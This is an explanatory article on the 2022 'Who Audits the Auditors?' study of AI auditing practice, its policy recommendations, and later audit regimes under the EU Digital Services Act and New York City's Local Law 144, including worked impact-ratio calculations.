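# "Who Audits the Auditors?": the Algorithmic Justice League's 2022 study of AI auditing and what followed

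## The 2022 study and what auditors reported

In an AI audit, also called an algorithmic audit, an auditor evaluates an AI system against stated criteria and reports the findings to the company behind it, to the public or to an authority. The criteria can cover bias, accuracy, privacy, security, legal compliance and the labour practices behind the data. Interest in audits grew after software wrongly denied people welfare benefits, mortgages or kidney transplants, or helped police arrest the wrong person. By early 2022, consultancies were selling audits, large technology companies had internal teams doing them, and New York City had passed a law requiring them for hiring software. Researchers had interviewed the engineers who build AI systems about fairness, but nobody had studied the auditors comprehensively.

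The Algorithmic Justice League, a US organisation that uses art and research to publicise the harms of AI, set out to do that. Its founder, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, became known for an audit, the 2018 "Gender Shades" study, in which she and Timnit Gebru compared the accuracy of commercial facial analysis software across combinations of gender and skin type. According to the University of Oxford's profile page *Dr Joy Buolamwini*, the work pushed three technology companies to stop selling facial recognition to police. In 2019, she and Inioluwa Deborah Raji studied how publicly naming the companies had affected their products. So the League already had experience of auditing from the outside, and the growing audit trade worried it. Outsiders could rarely check a company's claim that its product had been audited, and the League feared that an uncheckable claim might do more harm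 than no claim at all.

The result was *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a paper for FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The conference version lists Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini as authors. The version on the preprint server arXiv (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2023) adds Emma Harvey and Martha Czernuszenko.

### Three kinds of auditor

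"Who Audits the Auditors?" classifies auditors by their relationship to the auditee, the organisation whose system or practices they examine. The AI Now Institute, a research group, has since adopted the same classification.

A first-party auditor works for the organization being audited. Facebook, Microsoft, Google and Twitter all had such teams at the time. In principle, these auditors can see everything and are close to the people who can fix a fault, but the public seldom learns what they found or whether anyone acted on it. The paper cites Amazon as an exception. In 2018 the press reported that the company had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

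A second-party auditor is an outsider under contract to the auditee. The best documented case concerns pymetrics, a start-up that sold employers a screening test. Applicants play twelve short games, and a model trained on how an employer's best current staff played picks out the applicants who resemble them. The company promised that every model it deployed would satisfy the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 50% of white applicants pass and 35% of Black applicants do, the ratio is 0.7 and the model fails.

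In 2020 pymetrics paid Northeastern University to have a team under Christo Wilson check that promise. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit. The team read the source code and confirmed that it calculated the ratio correctly and kept demographic data out of the training. They then acted as a dishonest client, feeding in doctored staff data to try to produce a biased model, and found no way to get one past the tests. They also found that nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from uploading an untested model. The company relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer to prevent this. The team judged this reasonable and passed the company.

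Wilson's team took steps to protect its independence. The money went to the university as a grant and arrived in full before the team delivered its findings. The team kept its tests secret from pymetrics and could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson posted the contract, the budget, his non-compete agreement and a lightly redacted final report on his page *Algorithm Audits*. But the team had agreed beforehand not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or of demographic categories, and not to test combinations such as Black men or Asian women. It also did not examine whether the games measure anything that matters for a job, a question it considered beyond the competence of computer scientists.

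Wilson and colleagues called the exercise a "cooperative audit", but pymetrics marketed it as a third-party audit. Many members of the FAccT community objected in an open letter, because the company had funded the study and its employees had co-authored the paper. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argued the case in detail. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, and Wilson sat on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper. Young, Katell and Krafft also doubted that the paper would have appeared if the results had been unfavorable. This is a guess, and the contract is evidence against it, since it let the auditors publish unfavorable findings. However, the joint paper was written only because both parties agreed to it after the audit had ended.

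Their complaint about scope is harder to answer because the company had a large say in what question the audit addressed. Advance payment and secret tests protect only the auditor's verdict on that question. Under the paper's definitions, this was a second-party audit because there was a contract.

HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments to employers, hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA assessed documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company who had a stake in the tool. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) quotes HireVue's side as struck by how widely the auditors had looked for these people. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the audit covered pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires. HireVue (2021)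 then announced that the audit had found its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", a statement that did not limit the finding to the assessments ORCAA had audited. Critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results and of putting the full report behind a non-disclosure agreement. *Who Audits the Auditors?* cites Alex Engler for this criticism. Engler examined the early hiring audits in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* and concluded that auditing would not produce accountability on its own.

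Both companies could tell customers that an outsider had audited them, but customers could read nearly everything about one audit and little about the other. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on the design of third-party AI audits, points to a long record in other industries of auditors who were compromised because the organizations they audited had selected, paid or employed them.

A third-party auditor, in the paper's sense, has no contract with the organization it audits. Laws and company statements often use the phrase for any outside auditor, including one that organization hires. The standard example is ProPublica's 2016 analysis of scores that the company Northpointe sold for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica found that the scores wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Newsrooms, civil liberties groups, academics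 and the US standards agency NIST do similar work, though some also take on contracts. Third-party audits have done the most to make the public aware of algorithmic harm.

### Who answered the survey

The research had three stages. The team first compiled a catalogue of 438 people and 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing. It then held ten interviews of 45 to 60 minutes: four with first-party auditors, four with second-party auditors, one with a journalist who does third-party audits and one with Meredith Whittaker of AI Now. Whittaker said AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". The interviewees included the chief executives of pymetrics and ORCAA, so parties to the two contested audits helped shape the questions that followed.

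The survey ran from 23 September to 29 October 2021 and drew 152 responses. Of these, 57 came from people on the invited list, about one in eight of the people in the catalogue. The other 95 came from people the team reached by posting the link on social media and in the League's newsletter. People who follow an organisation that campaigns against algorithmic harm are more likely than most to think that auditing matters and that companies resist it, so the sample is weak evidence of how common such views are among auditors in general.

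Only 56 of the 152 respondents had worked on an audit, and 43 to 46 of them answered most of the questions about practice. Twelve respondents described themselves as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party. They could choose more than one type, so at least 17 of the 56 chose none of the three. Ninety of the 152 respondents were in the United States, as were 34 of the 56 auditors. Africa, Asia and South America had one auditor each.

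The team also chose to study professional auditors and did not systematically seek out people who audit in other ways, such as residents who investigate a system that affects their own neighbourhood. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) trace the audit study back to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers measured discrimination together and communities organised surveys of their own towns. They argue that social science later drifted away from those communities as it pursued statistical rigour. A sample with more people from that tradition would probably have given different answers to the survey's questions about affected communities, on which the professionals did poorly.

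### What auditors said they do

The four most common methods among auditors in the survey were all quantitative, and more than 70% of auditors used each one. They included checking input data for bias and measuring accuracy for individual subgroups. Over three quarters of auditors assessed the model's accuracy or fairness on sample data, and as many assessed the quality of the training data. About half looked at the engineering process or at whether people could report harm. Fewer than 40% tested how a system withstands adversarial use, and about a quarter checked whether the auditee protects whistleblowers.

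Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, which at these sample sizes means three or four people. Most built their own, and 38% used none of the ready-made toolkits on the survey's list. Reid Blackman, who ran the consultancy Virtue, gave a reason besides the field's immaturity. He said the toolkits offer competing mathematical definitions of fairness, and because a system cannot satisfy all of them at once, somebody has to make an ethical choice about which one suits the case. A common standard would have to make that choice for everyone or leave it open. Without a standard, two auditors can both do competent work on the same product and reach opposite verdicts.

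Some 74% of the auditors surveyed said they assessed fairness for groups beyond those the law protects. But when the survey listed specific categories, age, race or ethnicity, and sex were the only ones that more than half selected. The survey also found that 65% said they looked at intersections, such as Black women as a group distinct from Black people and women separately, but the research team could not verify this because so few auditors shared their work. The interviews suggest why practice might lag. Alex Vaughan of pymetrics said that clients had no legal duty to test for very small groups and that the samples were too small anyway. His chief executive, Frida Polli, feared that correcting a model for intersectional groups could itself break discrimination law.

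Disclosure, meaning the release of methods or results beyond the auditor and the auditee, was rare. Of the 43 auditors whom the survey asked for a link to their audit process, seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Several cited client confidentiality, and O'Neil told the interviewers that clients would not hire her if she insisted on publishing. But the survey was anonymous, and linking to one's own audit would reveal one's identity. Some auditors with public reports may have withheld links for that reason, so four in 43 is better read as a sign that publication was uncommon than as a publication rate.

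The paper includes one finding meant to reassure auditors who fear publicity. Respondents were asked to name "best in class" auditors, and everyone named by more than one respondent had at least one public audit. O'Neil got nine mentions, and Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji got six. This is weak evidence that openness earns trust, because respondents could hardly name auditors whose work they had never seen. Buolamwini and Raji also co-wrote the study, which recruited respondents partly through Buolamwini's organisation.

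The widest gap between auditors' beliefs and the evidence of their practice concerned involving the people most at risk of harm. Of 46 auditors who answered, 19 (41%) called this involvement critical, but only two of the 19 linked to a method that showed it. Costanza-Chock and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from the survey why the other 17 did not. Those auditors may have been bound by confidentiality, or they may never have involved the people at risk. One interviewee, head of internal audit at a social media company, leaned towards the second explanation. This person had seen plenty of workshops and sticky notes but had never seen any of it "translate into model and into code and into data".

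Of the same 46, 35% either did not know what harm incident reporting was or left it out of their audits, and another 30% considered reports of actual harm but did not treat them as critical. Some interviewees knew of no monitored channel for such reports except social media.

### What stood in their way

Auditors ranked the auditee's unwillingness to be audited at all as the biggest barrier, followed by cost. Companies have a legal reason to refuse, because an audit creates a record that a plaintiff can ask for. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the audit firm Parity, said that many company lawyers feel safer if nobody has measured how much a model discriminates. Whittaker described lawyers who blocked internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability". As long as audits remain voluntary, the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse, and the systems that do get audited are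 probably better than the rest.

Once an audit is under way the difficulty changes. The survey asked auditors which of their needs went unmet, and 43 answered.

| Unmet need | Auditors reporting it, of 43 |
|---|---|
| Commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time | 28 (65%) |
| Power to require specific changes before deployment | 23 (53%) |
| Power to require changes to engineering practices | 22 (51%) |
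| Access to reports of harm after deployment | 18 (42%) |
| Access to the system's outputs or decisions | 17 (40%) |
| Ability to publish an audit report | 16 (37%) |
| Ability to create an internal audit report | 16 (37%) |
| Access to people who have used or will meet the system | 15 (35%) |
| Access to technical inputs | 15 (35%) |
| Access to the people who build or deploy the system | 10 (23%) |

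The top three rows all concern what happens after the auditor has found something. Auditors could usually talk to the engineers, and most could access the technical inputs, but they could not make anyone act. In answer to a separate question, 80% reported having recommended changes that the auditee did not make. The paper gives no denominator for that figure, which would include an auditor who had only one of fifty recommendations rejected, and some rejected recommendations will have been bad. The 65% figure is more informative because it concerns the terms of the work. Most of these auditors began without any promise that the auditee would deal with what they found.

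No first-party auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or to technical parts of the system, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors. The survey included only 16 second-party auditors, so 58% can only mean seven of the twelve who answered, and 50% of the third-party group means five people at most. With so few people, the difference between 58% and 50% is noise. The difference between none and half is large enough to take seriously even in a sample this small, and it fits what the interviewees said. It is odd that clients so often withheld what their own hired auditors needed, and the survey did not establish whether the cause was trade secrecy, poor record-keeping or a contract the client had written narrowly.

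Third-party auditors have to collect their own data, which carries a legal risk in the United States. The journalist interviewed for the study scrapes public web pages, often against a site's terms of service. The journalist named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, as probably the biggest barrier. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the Act, but the journalist was only partly reassured because courts were divided.

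First-party auditors have access but face other constraints. The social media company's head of internal audit thought the team would be safest inside the risk and compliance department but would get the least done there, because model owners dislike getting emails from lawyers. Employees and contractors also have difficulty publishing their results. Among first- and second-party auditors, 30% could disclose their results at most half of the time, and some of these never could, while half of the third-party auditors said they always did.

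## The six recommendations and the objections to them

*Who Audits the Auditors?* ends with six recommendations, mainly for lawmakers. Companies that own or operate AI systems should have to undergo independent audits against clear standards, tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, and disclose the key findings of audits. Auditors should consider real-world harm, and people should have a standard way to report it. Auditors should also directly involve the people a system is most likely to hurt. The sixth recommendation is to evaluate auditors and perhaps accredit them. Practitioners in the survey broadly supported the first four proposals but were divided on the last two.

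| Question put to respondents | Answers |
|---|---|
| Should the law require AI audits? | 95% yes: 53% for high-stakes systems only, 42% for all systems |
| Should the law require disclosure of results? | 82% yes: 42% in full, 39% key metrics only |
| Should the law define what an audit is? | 47% yes; 53% preferred standards without a definition |
| Who is responsible for bias in a bought-in tool? | 86% said both the vendor and the client |
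| What kind of regulator should oversee audits? | 73% preferred several agencies, each covering its own industry |

"Who Audits the Auditors?" attributes the 95% and 82% figures to AI auditors in its recommendations, but in the survey results both figures are for all 152 respondents, most of whom were not auditors.

### Mandatory audits

Auditors had named companies' refusal to undergo an audit as their biggest barrier, which a legal duty would directly address. Respondents ranked a law requiring audits first among 13 possible measures. Some respondents sell audits and would gain customers from such a law, but only about eight of the 152 did not favour one, so nearly all the non-auditors must have supported it too.

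Costanza-Chock and colleagues would place the duty on both the vendor and the organisation that uses the system, because each tends to blame the other when something goes wrong. They leave open whether it should cover every system or only high-stakes ones.

They also leave open how tightly the law should define an audit. O'Sullivan wanted a definition because she expected a vague law to bring a rush of disingenuous firms selling audits. O'Neil feared that legislators would define the term too narrowly. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, reviews research on other kinds of audit that gives each of them some support. One study found that food inspectors who looked at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. When Belgium moved to more rule-based standards for financial audits, errors fell. But overly detailed standards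 can also lead auditors to follow checklists mechanically and handle unusual cases badly. *Outsider Oversight* suggests starting from existing law, because it is easier to audit whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination, than to audit whether there is bias.

An audit changes little if the company can ignore it, so Costanza-Chock and colleagues also want regulators to develop ways of enforcing the findings. In support, they write that 65% of auditors receive neither a commitment from the auditee to address problems nor the power to require changes to the product or to engineering practices. But their table counts these three needs separately, and 65% is only the share who lacked a commitment. Since 51% lacked power over engineering practices, at most 51% lacked all three, and possibly none did. The 65%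 who lacked a commitment are still enough to support the case for enforcement.

### Notice to the people affected

People cannot contest an algorithm's decision if they do not know that an algorithm made it. Respondents ranked a duty to notify those people second. Costanza-Chock and colleagues also call for rights to opt out and to appeal, and they want auditors to check that both work in practice.

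They concede that a legal duty to notify people may achieve little, since companies do not always obey the one already in the EU's data protection law. Notices can also fail even when companies comply. *Outsider Oversight* points to the privacy pop-ups that followed EU rules on cookies, which tired users out without doing much for their privacy. A notice that software rejected someone's loan application would arrive less often than a pop-up and matter more, but mainly if the person can appeal.

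### Disclosure

The paper's most developed argument starts from O'Neil's remark that clients would not hire her if she insisted on publishing. Auditors who insist on openness lose work to those who do not, so even auditors who favour publication sign confidentiality agreements. No single auditor can change this. But if the law requires every auditee to disclose key results and methods, clients gain nothing by looking for an auditor who will keep them confidential, and auditors who insist on openness no longer lose work.

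Mandatory disclosure works only if audits are compulsory too. Otherwise, a company that dislikes publicity can skip the audit, and having to disclose the results gives it another reason to. The law must also state precisely what companies have to disclose, or auditors will compete to reveal the least. Even then, a company that can no longer pay an auditor to keep quiet can still choose a lenient one. In research cited in *Outsider Oversight*, car owners who could choose their inspector picked lenient ones. New York City's hiring law would later be a practical test of mandatory disclosure.

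Costanza-Chock and colleagues leave open how much companies should have to reveal, because full publication could help competitors or people who want to abuse the system. They offer as models restaurant inspections, which health departments publish, and airline safety audits, which the industry's association keeps in a database and releases to vetted parties on request. Raji and her co-authors propose a register of all audit reports, with summaries available publicly or on request. They found mixed evidence that publicity improves behaviour. In one study, food businesses complied better once inspectors' results became public, but other studies found such schemes ineffective.

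Disclosure also helps catch auditors' mistakes. The journalist interviewed for the study gives each audited company the method, data and code behind the audit, because the company has a strong incentive to find errors.

### Reports of harm and the people harmed

Harm incident reporting came third in the ranking. Interviewees said few of the existing channels work well. Polli said people were free to send pymetrics feedback, "but we don't solicit information." Costanza-Chock and colleagues want the law to require vendors and operators to report incidents, with common standards for responding and databases to hold the reports.

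Here too, the discussion in "Who Audits the Auditors?" overstates the results. It describes 65% of auditors as considering the analysis of real-world harm important. That figure appears to include the 30% who said they looked at reports of harm but did not treat them as critical, which would leave about 35% who treated them as critical.

Experience in other fields suggests that complaints are useful but skewed. *Outsider Oversight* cites research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. But residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely than others to report problems in their streets to city hotlines. If auditors chose their targets by counting complaints about algorithms, they could overlook the people this recommendation is meant to protect. Raji and her co-authors therefore say that the national reporting system they want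 must actively seek reports from minorities.

The fifth recommendation, to involve those people in the audit itself, is based on the view that they know of harms that the data doesn't show. Whittaker described this work as messy and without a rubric, and said it meant taking the train to where people live and sitting with them, not just holding a town hall meeting. Costanza-Chock and colleagues accept that this is expensive and call for investment across the field. An internal audit lead at a technology company doubted that companies would listen anyway, and described meetings with civil society groups at a company that had fired staff who opposed its contracts with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

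The AI Now Institute, where Whittaker was faculty director at the time of the interviews, later objected that participation demands even more from communities with few resources while lending legitimacy to the company. Funding would address the first objection but not the second, because the recommendation lets people contribute to the audit without giving them the power to stop the system.

### Accreditation

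Seventy-five respondents ranked formal accreditation of auditors last among their regulatory priorities. Costanza-Chock and colleagues nevertheless recommend a system for evaluating auditors and ask policymakers to consider accreditation, because many auditors doubted the rigour of their peers. O'Neil worried that technically competent but naive auditors would not notice when a narrow audit was a way of gaming the process. The low ranking also does not necessarily mean that respondents opposed accreditation, since someone who thought it premature before any standards existed could reasonably rank it last.

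"Who Audits the Auditors?" says accreditation must not become a rubber stamp or shut out independent researchers, journalists, civil society and community groups, who may have first-hand experience of harmful systems and a strong motive to expose them. A professional association, a public agency or an international standards body could run the scheme. The paper also calls for heavy investment in training and tools, whatever happens with accreditation.

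The evidence is better for training than for credentials. According to *Outsider Oversight*, studies of stricter licensing for accountants, dentists and teachers found little consistent improvement in quality, while a randomised trial found that training and peer review made food inspections more accurate and consistent. Raji and her co-authors still favour accreditation. Auditors had to be accredited in every scheme they surveyed where the auditee chose and paid an outside auditor under third-party rules.

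### The case against relying on audits

In 2023 the AI Now Institute objected more broadly to making audits the centre of AI policy. It argues that without agreement on which harms count, audits will probably become box-ticking. It cites O'Neil, who said she would never take on an audit of Facebook because the harms were too diffuse. Audits also regulate process by requiring companies to document and inspect, whereas a firm rule would forbid something, and large companies can absorb the expense of the paperwork. An audit can establish that a system works as intended without anyone asking whether the system would be just if it worked perfectly.

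AI Now sees industry's enthusiasm for audits as a warning. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others have built their own audit tools, and a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress in 2022 that prescriptive regulation was premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks. Companies can also easily disband their in-house teams. Twitter cut its ethics team after Elon Musk took over, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023.

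This argument is strong against voluntary audits, which Costanza-Chock and colleagues also reject, but weaker against mandatory ones. A ban on a technology may need no auditor, but a ban on discriminatory hiring software needs someone to measure discrimination. AI Now itself speaks well of inspections by regulators with a narrow legal question to answer, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago's algorithms. Such inspections are close to the first recommendation, with the state as auditor. The lobbying shows that companies prefer audits to prohibitions, but this does not establish that audits displace stronger measures, because legislators might not have passed the prohibitions anyway.

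### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act offers evidence on what happens when audits become compulsory. Its strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines that 10% of the EU population visits each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the services covered by these rules in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Each service must be audited yearly by an organisation that the Act calls independent, but the company chooses and pays this organisation, which makes it a second-party auditor in the study's terms. According to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), the reports must be public, and any opinion short of positive must come with recommendations.

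Before the first reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warned that the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) could dominate this market and bring their existing habits into it. They found several weaknesses in the rules. A platform may hire the firm that already audits its accounts, and that firm could lose its other fees if it displeases the platform. The platform also proposes the benchmarks for its own audit, and an auditor who wants better ones can say so and still give a "positive with comments" opinion. Auditors may leave out whatever they could not audit if they explain why, and Terzis and colleagues expected them to use this clause to avoid difficult social questions.

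Much of this came true. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The Act's central duty is to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as those to fundamental rights or public health. When auditing this duty, the auditors mostly checked whether procedures and documents existed, and most of their opinions were favourable. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress received no opinion on it because the Commission was already investigating them. An industry group that includes the three firms had advised auditors to withhold an opinion in such cases because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen.

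X, formerly Twitter, was the exception. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on systemic risk despite an open investigation. X claimed, for instance, that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks, but it never showed the auditor one. The company declined to follow FTI's recommendations and replaced the firm with BDO, which withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation. The switch spared X a second set of negative opinions, but that alone does not prove X was looking for a more lenient auditor, because changing auditors is legal and some EU audit rules require it.

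Yet hired auditors do report failures. According to KPMG, which audits platforms under the Act, 18 of the 19 services received a negative overall report in the first year. Most opinions on individual duties were positive, so a few failures were evidently enough to make the overall report negative. KPMG (2026) also found that negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% in the second year, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The rest were positive with comments. These three shares add up to 100%, which suggests that withheld opinions are not counted. If so, a change like the one at X would improve the statistics even if the platform had not improved.

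Comparing platforms is no easier. An analysis in Tech Policy Press of the first audits of recommender systems, the software that selects what users see, found that platforms and auditors had each developed their own definitions and methods.

The 2026 reports, not all of which are out, include a firmer verdict. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe alternatives. FTI rejected that argument, but Pornhub did not change its policy after either audit. The Commission had by then issued guidelines on protecting minors, which gave auditors a definite standard to apply. But FTI had also criticised X, so its willingness to be critical may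 matter as much as the guidelines.

Terzis and colleagues propose fixes that regulators could make under the existing law, under which platforms would still choose and pay their auditors. Regulators could specify what information auditors should receive, require auditors to list every document a platform refused to hand over, and check whether particular firms consistently play down particular risks.

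### Protecting auditors who have no contract

The first recommendation calls for independent audits but does not settle who should select and pay the auditor. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and her co-authors suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. They also want an oversight board that could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. The United States created a similar board for financial auditors after Enron collapsed.

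People who audit without a contract need access and legal protection. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. "Who Audits the Auditors?" points to NIST's facial recognition tests as an example of access, because companies run their models through a special interface without having to hand them over. It also proposes professional standards that would limit an auditor's legal liability. An auditor who sold a company's information to a competitor or ignored security rules could lose accreditation. Public interest groups, law firms and journalists could all qualify, whereas under the Digital Services Act outside researchers who want a platform's data must be vetted and affiliated with a research organisation.

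The authors acknowledge that their evidence comes from other industries and mostly tests one design feature at a time. Their plan would also let whoever grants accreditation decide which journalists and campaigners can investigate in relative safety. The AI Now Institute would instead give immunity from hacking charges to anyone who does research in good faith, and strong legal protection to web scraping. That broader protection seems sufficient for material that a company has already put on the public web. The case for accreditation is stronger when an auditor wants to see a company's internal data.

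## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 on 10 November 2021, twelve days after the League's survey closed. It was one of the first US laws to require audits of AI hiring tools, and it included versions of three measures that the study later recommended (compulsory audits, notice and disclosure). The law took effect in January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, was still revising its rules. The department issued the final rules on 6 April and planned to begin enforcement on 5 July (Mobley and Flanagan, 2023, *New York City set to enforce AI law*).

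### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) allows employers and employment agencies to use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year. They must post a summary of the results on their websites. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

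The audit consists mostly of calculating the same impact ratio that pymetrics used. The auditor calculates it for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race, so a complete audit contains 23 ratios. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

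The law sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the worked examples in the city's rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could post it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though ordinary discrimination law would still apply. The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines, not from this law, and federal support for it may be weakening. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement against "disparate impact" (practices that disadvantage a group, whether or not anyone intended it) contradicts the main federal law on job discrimination.

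The law is narrower in several ways than Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended. It binds only employers and agencies, not vendors. Employers can inform applicants through a general notice on their careers page. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The audit also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. Groves and colleagues analysed the public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had shaped both this omission and the definition of the tools that the law covers, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of the published audits.

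### Who counts as independent

The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group able to judge objectively and impartially. They exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, anyone who works for the employer or vendor, and anyone with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. They do not mention the audit fee. In one of the city's examples, the employer asks the vendor for an audit and the vendor gives the auditor the data.

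An auditor paid by the employer or vendor can therefore be legally independent. The 2022 study classes such an auditor as second-party because it works under contract. The Northeastern team that audited pymetrics would probably have met New York's test for independence. A newspaper or campaign group with no contract could meet it too, but would need applicant data that only the employer or vendor holds.

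In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) defend paid auditors. They work for BABL AI, a firm that does these audits. They regard an auditor as independent if it either has no contract with the auditee or takes a fee for the audit under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, and they point out that financial auditors normally work under the second arrangement. But financial auditors in the United States also answer to an oversight board, and Lam and colleagues themselves want AI auditors to have standard training and accreditation. Local Law 144 doesn't require such training or accreditation, and it doesn't stop an employer from replacing an auditor whose results it dislikes.

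A fixed formula leaves a lenient auditor less discretion than the vague duties that auditors assess under the EU's Digital Services Act, and most of the discretion that remains is over the data.

### Working out a ratio when data are missing

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If another 20 people applied without stating their sex, the auditor must report their number but leaves them out of the calculation, so the published ratio is still 0.8.

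Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far such a ratio could be from its true value. They assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group whose ratio was being calculated, and that the selection rate of the most selected group stayed as reported. Under these assumptions, the ratio is lowest if none of the unknown applicants advanced and highest if all of them did.

| Treatment of the 20 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
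|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40/100 = 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, none advanced | 40/120 = 33% | 0.67 |
| All women, all advanced | 60/120 = 50% | 1.00 |

If *n* members of a group applied, *s* of them advanced, and there are *x* other applicants whose group is unknown, the group's selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). Dividing both bounds by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the bounds on the ratio.

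Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that all 20 are unlikely to be women. The employer could narrow the range, because it knows how many of the 20 advanced even if it does not know their sex. If nine advanced and all 20 were women, the women's ratio would be 0.82. The law does not require employers to publish how many applicants of unknown sex advanced, but Gerchick and colleagues think future laws should.

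Missing data matter most for small groups. Another of the city's worked examples has 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants, with a ratio of 0.85, and 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. If all 250 belonged to this group, its ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78, too wide a range to be useful. If the unknown applicants resembled the others, about four would belong to the group and its ratio would be between 0.77 and 0.95, which could still be above or below 0.8.

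Those 41 people are 1.6% of the applicants in the example, and the rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group below 2%. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino object in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) that several groups make up less than 2% of New York's population, so the exemption can exclude some of the people the law should protect. Both work for Eticas, which sells software for complying with the law. There is a statistical case for the exemption, because a ratio based on a handful of people is mostly noise, but it also means auditors don't have to check how these tools treat the smallest groups.

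### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, tried to find every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They knew of no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers and auditors. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit.

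Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains so many ratios that many audits would include a low one even if low ratios were rare. If 4% of ratios fell below 0.8, independently of each other, an audit with 23 ratios would have about a 60% chance of including at least one. Wright and colleagues found roughly this rate in an earlier set of 13 reports, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. In the larger study, all the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a selection or scoring rate below four-fifths of the white rate. The others showed no clear pattern.

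Many employers, then, did publish figures that look bad for them, which is some evidence that compulsory disclosure works.

Missing data make the ratios above 0.8 less reassuring. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Where audits gave the number missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. If they were distributed like the known applicants, the figure was 28%. These percentages measure how often the published data leave open whether a tool met the four-fifths rule, not how many tools discriminate.

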